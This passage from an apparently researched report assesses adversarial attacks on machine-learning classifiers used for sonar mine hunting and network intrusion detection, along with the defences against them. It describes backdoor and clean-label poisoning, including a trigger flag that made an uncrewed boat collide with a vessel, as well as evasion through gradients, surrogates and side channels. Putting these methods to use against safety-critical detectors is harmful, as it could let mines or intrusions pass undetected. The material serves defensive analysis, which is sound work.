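The backdoor results also have limits. The trigger was so extreme that a basic range check would catch it, and nobody showed that real traffic could carry it. The backdoor never fooled XGBoost, a conventional model used for comparison, but the researchers trained XGBoost only on clean data, so the comparison doesn't show whether it can resist backdoors. They cite earlier work that planted strong backdoors in XGBoost.

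### When every label is right

Checking labels would expose the backdoors described so far, because they depend on malicious items labelled as benign. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by using correctly labelled items. In *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection*, Lee and Lee (2023) give the example of a picture of a dog that an attacker has altered slightly. A person still sees a dog, but inside a neural network the picture's features resemble those of a certain cat. A network trained on the picture learns to associate those features with dogs, and later labels the cat a dog.

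In their scenario, pirates film a ferry approaching a ship. For each frame, the pirates make a poisoned image, using a picture of a small boat as the base. They publish the images as a new dataset, which the developer of a collision-avoidance system uses for training. When the pirates later approach a real ship by boat in a similar place, the system is supposed to mistake their boat for a ferry. By the logic of the dog and cat example, though, it should instead learn to label the ferry a boat.

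In the experiment, the retrained detector misclassified the target in all 168 frames of one video clip but in none of the 528 frames of another. The attacker builds the attack around particular images, so it may work only in scenes very similar to them. A mine layer would find it hard to predict the sonar image that closely.

*Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM* (Ingle, Patil and Pawale, 2025) reports a similar attack on a ship's camera system. The attack identifies the parts of each image that matter most to a neural network and concentrates the changes there. Poisoning reduced accuracy on rafts from 88.6% to 64.3% but changed accuracy on boats, kayaks and ferries by no more than about two percentage points.

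This is weak evidence. The dataset's list of classes doesn't include rafts, so it is unclear what the raft figures measure. The paper also reports that the detector labelled 36.1% of rafts as boats but misclassified only 35.7% of rafts in total.

Clean-label attacks also have a drawback for the attacker. According to *CEPA* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors in image classifiers, a clean-label backdoor may require a high share of poisoned images, or noise that hides the features a network would normally use to recognise the object. Otherwise the network can classify the training images correctly without learning the trigger.

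### From ship cameras to mine sonar

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) report the best physical evidence of a backdoor at sea in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*. They tested Bauza, an uncrewed Royal Navy experimental boat that the University of Plymouth operates. When the boat loses contact with its operators, a camera-based object detector can take over. The boat then continues its mission unless the detector finds an object, in which case the boat stops and waits.

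The researchers, who had access to the training data, added a multicoloured flag to some images and changed the labels. They also poisoned the validation images, so the developers' accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem. They used a smaller boat with the same software for dangerous tests. The poisoned detector recognised a vessel normally until the printed flag came into view. It then misclassified the vessel, even from a considerable distance, and the uncrewed boat hit the vessel.

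Larger and brighter flags worked from farther away than small or camouflage-coloured ones. The position of the sun mattered, and salt and water drops on the camera weakened both the attack and ordinary detection. Walter and colleagues give no success rate, so the trial shows that such a backdoor can work at sea but not how reliably.

No open study appears to have poisoned a sonar mine classifier. The ship experiments are only a rough guide, because sonar cannot detect the colour of a flag. But they suggest that a backdoor could in one respect be easier to use than the evasion attacks in the vehicle trials. Evasion depends on finding a pattern that exploits an existing model, and small changes in viewpoint may stop it working. With a backdoor, the attacker trains the model to respond to a chosen trigger, which can be conspicuous. The trigger would still have to show up in sonar images from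 many angles, survive on the seabed and not attract a human operator's attention.

The small size of sonar datasets could help both attackers and defenders. The public set used for *Mine-JEPA* has 437 mine-like contacts, so an attacker who poisoned 1% of them would alter only about four. But an expert could also inspect every contact by hand, which nobody can do with two million network flows. The available studies don't show whether altering so few images would be enough to plant a backdoor.

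### Access and the checks that would catch it

The attacks with the strongest effects generally require the most access. The table compares them.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | For how long | Checks that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual poisoning | Traffic at one entry point | Several rounds of retraining | Comparing each new model with an old one on fixed test data, and methods based on medians |
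| Backdoor with wrong labels | Some training records and their labels, and later the trigger | Once before training, then during the attack | File hashes, independent relabelling, and a search for unusual groups of records |
| Poisoned context | A few labelled examples and later the trigger | Until somebody replaces the context | A record of each example's origin, and range checks |
| Clean-label poisoning | Some training images but not their labels | Once before training | File hashes if the attacker altered trusted data, and a search for unusual images |

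Walter and colleagues recommend hashing the training data and logging who has access to it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. It would reveal a doctored copy of a public dataset, provided the defender gets the correct hash from a trustworthy source, and it would reveal changes to stored data, as in the attack on Bauza. But a hash only shows that the data hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, so it offers no protection if the original publisher was the attacker, or if chaff was already in the traffic when the operators recorded it.

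Independent relabelling can help a defender check data from outside. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.5% are wrong, as with ten poisoned flows in a context of 2,000, the defender needs to check more than 500 for the same chance. One wrong label doesn't prove an attack, since public datasets such as CICIDS2017 contain honest mistakes. Relabelling a flow from its features alone is also hard, because the original labels often depend on knowing when researchers staged each attack.

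Automatic filters are less reliable. Walter and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise poisoned images. It found 71% of them, and 88% of the images it flagged were poisoned. If an attacker had poisoned 1% of a dataset, the filter would leave about 0.3% of the dataset poisoned, which might still be enough for a backdoor. Walter and colleagues suggest using the filter to choose images for closer inspection.

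These checks take time, so a navy that retrains its mine detectors within days of a new survey may have to skip some of them. It could keep the old model, run both models on the same survey, and have people examine any contact that only the old one classified as mine-like. This would catch a backdoor that entered with the new data, but not one that both models had learned from the same older dataset.

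## Field evidence on whether attackers evade AI intrusion detection

Researchers carried out every attack described so far, and most people who have studied the question doubt that real intruders do anything similar. Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy of Carleton University make the most detailed case for this view in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, revised in March 2026. They searched five catalogues for papers from 2022 onwards, because an earlier survey had criticised older work for rarely checking whether altered traffic was still malicious. From these papers they worked out what an attacker would need, and they argue that an outsider can rarely get it.

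### What an outsider would need

The attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. Some branches are alternatives, while others are requirements that the attacker must meet together. The tree first splits into changing features and changing packets.

To change features directly, an attacker needs access to the list of numbers inside the detector, knowledge of which numbers can change, and up-to-date knowledge of the model. An outsider normally has none of these. It is easier to start by changing packets, since intruders control their own traffic. But the changed packets must still work and carry out the attack, and choosing them also requires knowledge of the model.

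A second diagram, the taxonomy, sorts the obstacles by what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and how the model changes over time. Organisations that build their own detector keep it private, and a purchased detector may behave differently in each customer's network. The detector's verdicts go to the security team, not to the sender of the traffic. In some papers, the attacker has taken control of the detector and can read its verdicts. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker wouldn't need gradients and could try variations until one passed. They regard this as no longer a machine learning problem, though it would still be a problem for the defender.

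The limits on what an attacker can change are often simple. A flag that is already 1 can't go higher, and a packet can't have a negative length. An attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets. The receiving machine discards packets with faulty headers, and changing a packet's contents may destroy the malicious command inside.

Of these obstacles, the lack of feedback is much harder to get around than the others. An attacker who can change only a few features has fewer options, but one of them may still evade detection. The risk of breaking the attack comes mainly from editing packets. Verkerken and colleagues avoided it by running a slightly different command instead, and most of their detectors missed the modified attack.

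### Three routes that remain open

elShehaby and Matrawy don't claim that evasion is impossible. They identify three routes that could "potentially be lethal", and attach reservations to each.

The first is to change packets blindly, for example with random padding, which can make malicious traffic easier to detect. When elShehaby and Matrawy repeated the padding attack on four models and two protocols, it failed every time in five of the eight combinations. In the other three, the success rate was between 22.5% and 39.4%, and an intruder would not know which case applied.

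Another route uses side channels, such as the detector's response time or processor load. These readings also depend on network traffic and hardware, analyzing them takes a lot of computation, and the attacker has to stay connected long enough for somebody to notice. elShehaby and Matrawy count the 2025 experiment by Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini as an attack on packets, but the evasion it reported came from changes to features, so there is less support for using side channels than they suggest.

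An attacker's third route is to train a surrogate on current data. In a 2023 experiment called Adv-Bot, Debicha and colleagues considered an attacker who records traffic on infected machines and trains surrogate models on it. The attacker then changes the duration, packet count and byte count of the botnet's traffic until the surrogates classify it as benign. elShehaby and Matrawy object mainly that the experiment gave the attacker half of the target's training data, which nobody could collect by listening on a few infected machines. They add that an attack that works on a surrogate may fail against the real detector. Both points are fair, but an attacker may manage with much less data. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the attacker needed only benign traffic from a network they controlled and a guess at the detector's features.

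### Does retraining protect a detector?

Most experiments attack a model that never changes. elShehaby and Matrawy tested whether regular retraining would weaken an attack even if the new training data contained no attacked flows.

They used the CICIDS2018 dataset, which is divided into days, and selected 50 features after removing extreme values. The three detectors were a neural network with two hidden layers; a convolutional network, which looks for patterns across neighbouring inputs; and a linear support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary. They retrained each detector daily on a random sample from all the days so far, to keep it accurate on older traffic.

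The attacker knew everything about the first day's model and could change any feature. The researchers used the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is like PGD without the random starting point. They first attacked that day's model, then used the same gradients to attack the model after one and two rounds of retraining.

Before the attacks, all three detectors caught essentially every malicious flow and were at least 99.7% accurate. The table lists recall, then accuracy, both under attack.

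| Detector and attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, fast gradient sign | 51.3%, 75.6% | 88.0%, 93.8% | 89.6%, 96.6% |
| Neural network, PGD | 50.1%, 75.0% | 89.6%, 94.6% | 86.1%, 92.9% |
| Neural network, basic iterative | 50.1%, 75.0% | 89.5%, 94.6% | 86.3%, 93.0% |
| Convolutional network, fast gradient sign | 99.5%, 84.2% | 99.9%, 95.7% | 99.7%, 98.9% |
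| Convolutional network, PGD | 92.0%, 58.4% | 96.9%, 93.0% | 98.2%, 97.1% |
| Convolutional network, basic iterative | 93.9%, 68.8% | 96.9%, 93.2% | 98.7%, 97.9% |
| Support vector machine, all three attacks | 0%, 15.0% | 100%, 99.8% | 100%, 99.8% |

The recall of 89.6% in the first row is probably a misprint, because the other figures for that test imply about 94%.

The attack success rate against the neural network fell from about 50% to 14% or less, but an intruder with day-old gradients could still hide about one malicious flow in ten.

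The convolutional network's results provide little evidence about evasion. Even with current gradients, the attacks hid at most 8% of malicious flows. Accuracy fell mainly because the researchers also altered benign flows, and under PGD the detector wrongly flagged about 75% of those. Most of the detector's recovery therefore came from flagging fewer of these benign flows, which an intruder would not have altered.

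After one round of retraining, the support vector machine went from missing every attack to performing exactly as well as it had originally. Such a complete recovery is surprising, since the new training data overlapped with the old and, in Alatawi's experiment, attacks often transferred even between different kinds of model. One possible reason for the recovery is that the dataset's creators staged different attacks on different days, so a new day's data could change the model more than a day of ordinary traffic would.

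An attacker who also updated their gradients would probably undo most of the effect. The experiment compares fresh gradients with stale ones, and the retraining was not meant to make the new model harder to attack with its own gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy did not test such an attacker. They assume that the attacker needs at least a day or two to prepare, but the calculation itself is quick. In their work on the padding attack and related defences, they needed less than 45 minutes to produce 12,666 altered flows with each of two slower attacks.

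The delay would therefore come mostly from obtaining the new model. An attacker with one stolen copy would fall behind, but an insider could take every new version. An attacker with a surrogate might keep up by training it on recent traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes, which don't use gradients. Daily retraining also gives a patient attacker more chances to poison the model gradually.

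### Choosing features that are hard to alter

To decide which features a defender should drop, elShehaby and Matrawy calculate a Perturb-ability Score for each one, which is the geometric mean of five parts:

score = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄ · *p*₅)^(1/5)

- *p*₁ is 0 if the feature identifies a protocol, address or port, or describes something the connection needs in order to work, such as the service in use. Otherwise it is 1.
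- *p*₂ rises from 0.5 for a feature with two possible values to 1 for one with 255 or more. It is 0 if the value never changes.
- *p*₃ is 0.5 + 0.5/2ᵏ, where *k* is the number of other features that correlate strongly with this one.
- *p*₄ is 1 if the attacker controls the feature directly or through one closely related feature, 0.5 if the attacker can influence it only through several others, and 0 if the attacker has no access to it.
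- *p*₅ is 0.5 if the attacker would have to alter the whole flow, as with an average, and 1 otherwise.

If any part is zero, the whole score is zero. Features that score at least 0.87 count as easy to change. This threshold is roughly the fifth root of 0.5, the score of a feature with one part at 0.5 and the others at 1. If the longest gap between the attacker's packets correlates with one other feature and the average gap with three, the longest gap scores 0.94 and the average gap 0.78, so only the longest gap is easy to change. By this measure, 38% of the features in UNSW-NB15 and 35% of those in CICIDS2018 are easy to change.

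Detectors seem to work well without the features that have nonzero scores. On UNSW-NB15, a neural network that used only features with a score of zero was 98.79% accurate, compared with 98.83% for one that used all the features.

The researchers also tried two attacks that followed some of the rules of network traffic. Against an undefended detector, one succeeded 19.8% of the time and the other 59.7%. When the researchers replaced every easily changed feature with a neutral value, both rates fell to zero. Adversarial training instead reduced the rates to 0.8% and 3.9%.

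The zeros are weaker evidence for the defence than they appear, because it probably overwrote whatever the attacks had changed, so the detector received almost the same input as it would have without an attack. A harder test would use an attacker who knew which features remained and concentrated on those.

Some of the remaining features may also be easier to change than their scores suggest. The detectors used the geographical region of the destination address and the application associated with the destination port. Malware that reports back to its owner can often change the region by using a server in another country.

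elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, go further and argue that a simple enough detector may need no separate defence. They tested about 2,200 combinations of network depth, number of features and other design choices. Under the largest changes, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against a network with one hidden layer and 30 features. They succeeded more than half the time against deeper networks that used all 123 features, even after adversarial training.

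The two groups of networks also differed in depth and number of features, so the comparison doesn't show that simplicity is better than adversarial training. The researchers attribute the result partly to gradient masking, which leaves the attack algorithm little usable slope to follow. Evasions still exist but are harder to find by that method, so an attacker who used trial and error might still succeed.

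### What practitioners have seen

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

They then obtained data from a security company's working detector for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. Among a small group of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades that still worked against a modern detector.

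This is good evidence that ordinary criminals can cause trouble for a learned detector without using any mathematics. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses more advanced methods, because the sample contained only pages that the detector was uncertain about. If a page had fooled the detector completely, the detector would have classified it as harmless with high confidence, and the page would not have been in the sample.

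They also studied a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so using fewer queries didn't mean taking less time. Academic researchers usually ignore this human effort. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

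A real attacker may also have to get past more than one model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and the first layers are meant to block attacks that rely on many attempts. Results don't appear immediately, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from each attempt. RAND argued that attackers have little reason to choose a sophisticated method when a simple one works.

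Several public lists describe evasions of commercial security products. *Case Studies Page*, an early collection of attacks on machine learning, includes cases involving the companies Proofpoint and Cylance and describes attacks as happening "in-the-wild". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) is more sceptical. It reviews such cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One of its objections is that the attackers of real products are sometimes researchers with no malicious intent, so it is unclear who would attack these products in real life.

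In the case closest to network intrusion detection, a team at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, studied a detector for command-and-control traffic, the messages between malware and the people who run it. PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic* labels the case an exercise and explains that the team attacked a model it had built itself, with training data and performance similar to those of the production model. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, instead lists the affected system as the company's malware detection system. The team queried the model it had built and adjusted the samples until they evaded it. An outsider would not have such similar training data or such easy access to the detector's verdicts.

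According to PromptRiskDB's *Botnet Domain Generation Algorithm (DGA) Detection Evasion*, the same company's researchers also used a general method of changing domain names to bypass a detector for names that botnets generate automatically. This was another exercise, but it is stronger evidence of a simple evasion because the method was not tailored to one model.

There is better evidence of real attackers getting past older kinds of detection. Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals also use, lets users change how their command-and-control traffic looks by editing a text file. Palo Alto Networks reports that such simple changes easily evade conventional detection, and that APT40, a hacking group that several governments attribute to the Chinese state, uses the tool. A capable group therefore already has an easy way to vary its traffic, similar to changing the command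 in Verkerken and colleagues' experiment, though this doesn't show that APT40 has fooled a learned detector.

A case study from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, also describes "polymorphic blending attacks", which make malicious traffic resemble the normal traffic of a particular network. Anomaly detectors would be a natural target. The study presents blending as one of several known techniques, which is much less informative than a documented incident involving a named detector.

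Some practitioners consider the threat important. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, calls adversarial attacks the primary issue for its learned detector of traffic from PowerShell Empire, another tool that intruders use, so it trained the detector on adversarial examples. However, Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in describing its product as robust, and concern about what attackers can do is not evidence that they have done it.

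### Replies to the sceptical case

None of these cases comes from a military network, where both sides have strong reasons to keep an incident secret. A successful evasion is also likely to go unreported because it raises no alert. Even if investigators later discovered the intrusion by other means, the missed detection alone would not show that the intruder had evaded the detector deliberately, since detectors also miss some ordinary attacks. To tell the difference, investigators would have to compare the traffic with the intruder's usual behaviour.

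Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The lack of reports is still fairly good evidence that ordinary criminals rarely use such methods, because there are many criminals and many companies that investigate them. It is much weaker evidence about a few state operations against well-chosen targets. This might explain why evidence of such attacks is missing, but it is not evidence that they happen.

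A state could also buy or steal the detector that its target uses. It could then test disguised attacks on its own copy without alerting the target, which would largely solve the problem of getting feedback. Some evidence suggests that a substitute can be good enough. In one exercise that PromptRiskDB describes, researchers built a substitute for an antimalware model, used the substitute's gradients to alter malicious files, and found that most of the files evaded the real model.

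Files are an easier case than network traffic, because their features don't depend on how another machine replies. As the sceptics point out, an anomaly detector that has learned from the target's own traffic may also behave quite differently from a purchased copy. A classifier that the vendor trains once and sends to every customer would be much more exposed. The exercise is evidence that this approach can work, but not that any state has used it against a network detector.

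An attacker can also avoid the feedback problem by using an attack that needs no queries. The Phantom State Attack is experimental evidence that such attacks can work on stored traffic captures, although Ennaji and colleagues found that its success depends heavily on the kind of traffic. An attacker still wouldn't know in advance whether a particular attempt would succeed.

The newest reply is that AI agents reduce the human effort needed for trial and error. If attacks require a lot of human effort, as the phishing competition suggests, an agent that can write variants, run them and study the results removes much of that effort. The attacker may not need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step. Gradients make this search more efficient by identifying the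 most important changes, but cheap computing can make up for some of the inefficiency of searching without them.

There is little direct evidence on whether attackers evade AI intrusion detection. ExtraHop's *Cyber Attacks in the Age of AI* (2026) states that attackers use AI to work faster and evade detection, and that the safeguards on AI models have largely failed to prevent this. ExtraHop sells network security products, and "evade detection" could mean many things other than fooling a learned model.

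Agents also don't solve the feedback problem by themselves. An agent with a private copy of the detector could test thousands of variants and use only the best, but on the target's network every failed variant may raise an alert, and a faster attacker would produce alerts faster. Automated trial and error therefore helps most when the attacker has the product or a good surrogate. To measure the effect, researchers could give an agent one copy of a detector, record the time and money it needs to find a disguise that keeps the attack working, and test that disguise on a second copy trained on another network's traffic.

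## Mine hunting in service and the checks around the classifier

The best field evidence on mine hunting comes from the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran reportedly began laying mines in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked the country. US forces searched for the mines with uncrewed vehicles that carried sonar. Public accounts describe the search in some detail but contain almost nothing about how well any classifier performed.

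### The mining of the Strait of Hormuz

About a fifth of the world's oil and gas passed through the strait before the war. Military Times' *The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026) cites a congressional report that Iran had nearly 6,000 mines. US forces destroyed 16 minelaying vessels on 10 March. Seth Jones, a defence analyst in Washington, warned that Iran still had hundreds of vessels that could each lay two or three mines. In June, the International Maritime Organization estimated that about 80 mines lay in key shipping lanes.

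The US clearance of the Strait of Hormuz took about four months. Stephen N R's *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* relays a Financial Times account of the operation. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar, mostly at night. When they found a suspicious object, divers could approach it from an inflatable boat and attach an explosive charge, or a robotic craft could destroy it.

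In late August, President Trump announced that the Navy had removed or detonated all the mines in the strait's international waters. Schuler's *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (2026) points out that two days later Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, claimed only that US forces had cleared the established shipping lanes. He credited divers, Navy SEALs and air power, and did not mention uncrewed vehicles. The same day, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, warned that drifting or uncharted mines might remain in and near those lanes.

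Iran has kept trying to lay more mines. On 30 August, US forces struck rocket launchers that the US military said were about to fire mines into the strait. On 29 November, a US aircraft destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat before it could lay any (Schuler, *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). US forces had destroyed a second boat of this kind by 4 December (Schuler, *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists*, 2026).

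Central Command maintains that the main routes are clear and that more than 4,000 commercial vessels have passed through under US protection. Iran has repeatedly claimed that tankers hit mines. The US military denied such claims in October, as Hilotin reported in *US military rejects Iranian mine-strike claims, says Hormuz transit lanes remain 'clear'*. Maritime security authorities had not confirmed the latest claims by the end of November.

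Four thousand passages without a confirmed mine strike are encouraging, but they don't show how many mines the search missed. The ships mostly used the routes that US forces had searched most carefully. Some mines let a set number of ships pass before they explode, as Femiani explained in Asia Times. Nobody outside Iran knows how many mines there were. The Financial Times account mentions only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May, and the US does not appear to have published how many mines it found. If Iran laid only a few, ships could have had the same safe record even with a poor detector.

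### The record of the uncrewed systems

Until 2025, the US Navy kept four Avenger-class minehunters in Bahrain. Their wood and fibreglass hulls allow them to work inside a minefield. The Navy replaced them with three littoral combat ships, which have aluminium hulls and must stay outside the minefield while their helicopters and uncrewed craft hunt for mines.

In March 2026, the Pentagon's testing office reported that it could not determine whether this arrangement was effective, because the Navy had not supplied enough data on the helicopters' systems for finding and destroying mines. The office also repeated an earlier finding that the ships' uncrewed minesweeping system, which doesn't depend on a classifier, was available only 29% of the time.

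Ethan Connell, a mine warfare analyst at George Mason University, told Military Times that in tests with dummy mines in clear water off Southern California, the systems sometimes reported more mines than were there and sometimes fewer. The article doesn't give counts or specify whether the errors came from the sonar, the software or the operators.

Admiral Caudle, the head of the Navy, has defended the equipment, according to Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is a very good package* (2026). Mike Sparks, a retired minesweeper commander, told Military Times that he was initially sceptical but now expected the equipment to succeed.

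The mine clearing in Hormuz has not settled the argument, because the three ships apparently took little part in it. The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz* cites reports that the ships had been in the Indian and Pacific oceans since at least early June. Small teams with their own boats and sonar vehicles did the work.

The Navy is still buying uncrewed systems. In October it chose three winners in a competition to modernise mine countermeasures (Ceder, *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology*, 2026). In November it ordered more Lionfish underwater drones (The Jerusalem Post, *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*).

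### Retraining a classifier in days

A classifier trained on one country's mines may miss another's. The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) aims to correct such gaps faster. Domino Data Lab, a San Francisco software company, won a $16.5 million award for the project in 2025 (Axios, *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*, 2025). The Navy followed this with a contract worth up to $99.7 million in late April 2026 (Stone, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, 2026).

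Domino's software manages the Navy's detection models, which other teams develop. It brings together data from side-scan sonar, cameras and other sensors, and developers use this data to train new versions of a model. The Navy can then load a new version onto its underwater vehicles, monitor how well different models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections.

The company told Stone that updating a model to recognise new mines used to take up to six months and now takes days. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* reports that the time to deploy a model fell from six months to six days, and the time to retrain one fell from 12 months to six days. Four other commercial products were part of the same system, so the improvement may not be due to Domino's software alone. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager,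 confirms that the process worked in an exercise in autumn 2023, when a team collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to operators. None of these accounts reports how many mines the updated models found or missed.

Fast retraining matters because a classifier's errors on an unfamiliar mine are likely to repeat. If the mine's highlight and shadow look more like a rock than like any mine in the training data, the classifier may miss every mine of that type on every pass. Retraining can correct all those errors at once.

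A wargame by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, gives an idea of the time available. Dee's *Unmanned MCM systems could help clear mines in the Strait of Hormuz* describes two possible minefields in the strait, each 40 by 100 kilometres. A vehicle whose sonar covers a strip 600 metres wide needs about 70 passes to cover one field. The plan called for 280 passes, which suggests two complete searches of each field. At 10 hours a pass, that is 2,800 hours of sonar work.

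The proposed force had 21 craft with mine-hunting sonar, so searching would take just under six days if they never stopped. If each were available only 29% of the time, like the minesweeping system, it would take about 19 days. The institute estimated that the whole clearance would take a few weeks if Iran did not seriously interfere. A six-month model update would be finished long after the search had ended, but a six-day update might be ready for the second pass over each field.

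However, the six days probably start only when the developers have suitable data, which means somebody must first find or capture a mine of the new type or simulate its sonar image. If an opponent alters a mine to deceive the classifier and the classifier labels it as harmless, the navy has no example to train on until a person or another sensor finds one. A rushed update also leaves less time to confirm that the new model still recognises older mines and to check the new training data for poisoning.

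### How much to leave to machines

Massimo Vianello, a retired Italian admiral, and Giovanni Giorguli, a retired master chief petty officer, published *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force* with the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) in September 2026. They accept that navies are investing heavily in AI and autonomous vehicles, but argue that this does not reduce the need for a specialised force with dedicated ships and highly trained people.

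Their argument depends on the uncertainty that mines create. Even old mines can close a route until somebody has formally cleared and verified it. Warships may be able to use a strait while merchant ships stay away because their owners and insurers think the risk is too high. A navy therefore has to convince owners and insurers that the route is safe, as well as destroy the mines. The rise in war-risk insurance prices at Hormuz supports this. They reached as much as ten times their prewar level, or about $10 million for a typical supertanker, although missiles and drones account for part of the increase.

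This is a good argument for trustworthy verification, but it doesn't show that people have to do the searching. Insurers might come to trust an automatic system with a long public record of finding test mines. No such record seems to exist, so for now insurers have to rely largely on a navy's word.

Sam Howard, a retired captain who commanded a US minesweeper, told Military Times that automation is not yet as effective as crewed ships have been. The older minesweepers helped clear more than 1,000 mines off Kuwait during the Gulf War, and the new systems have no comparable record.

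The main argument for autonomous systems is that they keep sailors out of the minefield, which Howard acknowledges was their purpose. In the press release *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM* (2026), published by Seapower Magazine, HII and Thales claim to have demonstrated the whole process from search to neutralisation. An underwater vehicle searched with a sonar that views objects from several angles. Operators then classified the contacts with the help of recognition software, although the companies call the process autonomous. A remotely operated vehicle found the mine-like contacts again and identified them by camera. The companies give no figures for mines found or missed.

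Naval Today's *US Navy selects Thales for next-gen mine-hunting systems* (2026) reports that the US Navy gave Thales a $53.9 million contract for two modules that combine a multiview synthetic aperture sonar with AI-assisted recognition. Sailors will use the software to classify sonar contacts from a safer distance.

The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, since both expect machines to search and people to make at least some of the decisions. For an integrity attack, it matters more whether a person or another sensor examines the contacts that the software has dismissed, and the public descriptions of these systems don't cover this.

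### How much a second look restores

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that a sonar detects 90% of mines, the classifier recognises 90% of those as mine-like, and inspection correctly identifies 95% of the ones that the classifier flags. The share of mines found is

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.77

If an evasion attack cuts the middle figure to 0.50, the share falls to 43%, although the other two stages work as well as before.

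Now add a second look at every detected contact, which also recognises half of the altered mines. If the two looks fail independently, both miss a given mine 25% of the time. The share found is then 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.95, or 64%. If the second look misses exactly the same mines as the first, the share stays at 43%. More generally, it is

0.90 × (1 − 0.50*q*) × 0.95

where *q* is the chance that the second look misses a mine that the first has missed.

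The table applies this to 100 mines among 1,000 harmless objects that the sonar also detects. Each look wrongly flags 10% of the harmless objects, independently of the other, and a team inspects everything that either look flags.

| Situation | *q* | Mines found | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, one look | – | 77 | 181 |
| Attack, one look | – | 43 | 145 |
| Attack, second look independent | 0.5 | 64 | 258 |
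| Attack, second look similar to the first | 0.8 | 51 | 244 |
| Attack, second look fooled in the same way | 1 | 43 | 235 |
| Attack, team inspects every contact | – | 86 | 1,090 |

The attack reduces the number of inspections from 181 to 145, which a busy team might welcome. If the attack fools a second look in the same way, that look adds 90 inspections and finds no more mines. Even inspecting every contact finds only 86 mines, because the sonar never detected ten of them and inspection misidentifies a few of the others. A complete second survey, in which the sonar could detect some of those ten, would find 66 mines, compared with 64 for a second look at the same contacts.

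A second classifier trained on the same images probably has a high *q*, as does a second pass along the same track. A pass from another direction should have a lower *q*, and a check by a camera or a person should have a lower one still, though ordinary concealment may defeat them too.

A navy could estimate *q* with altered practice mines. If the first look missed 20 of them and the second missed 16 of those 20, the estimate would be 0.8. With only 20 missed mines, the true value could lie between about 0.56 and 0.94, so a useful estimate would need a large trial.

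### Testing independence with several sensors

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tested whether different sensors can protect each other. They used Bauza, the uncrewed boat from their earlier work on backdoors. It has a camera, radar and a receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position. The test did not use sonar, and the objects in the test were surface vessels.

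Each sensor's display goes to its own neural network, which reports contacts with a confidence between 0 and 1. Three checks then adjust that confidence. The first asks whether another sensor reports the same object, the second whether the positions agree, and the third whether the size in the AIS message fits the size on radar. Passing a check adds a fixed amount to the confidence, and failing one subtracts it:

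*C*′ = *C* + *δ*₁*s*₁ + *δ*₂*s*₂ + *δ*₃*s*₃

Here *C* is the original confidence, each *δ* is the size of an adjustment, and each *s* is +1 for a pass or −1 for a failure. The system keeps the result between 0 and 1 and shows it to the operator without removing any contact.

All the attacks tried to create false contacts. In the first, an evolutionary algorithm altered the image to raise the confidence of both the AIS and radar networks, without access to their gradients. In the second, an attacker with full access to the camera's network added an adversarial patch. The third inserted false AIS and radar signals. The researchers ran demonstrations at sea, but the figures come from recorded scenes.

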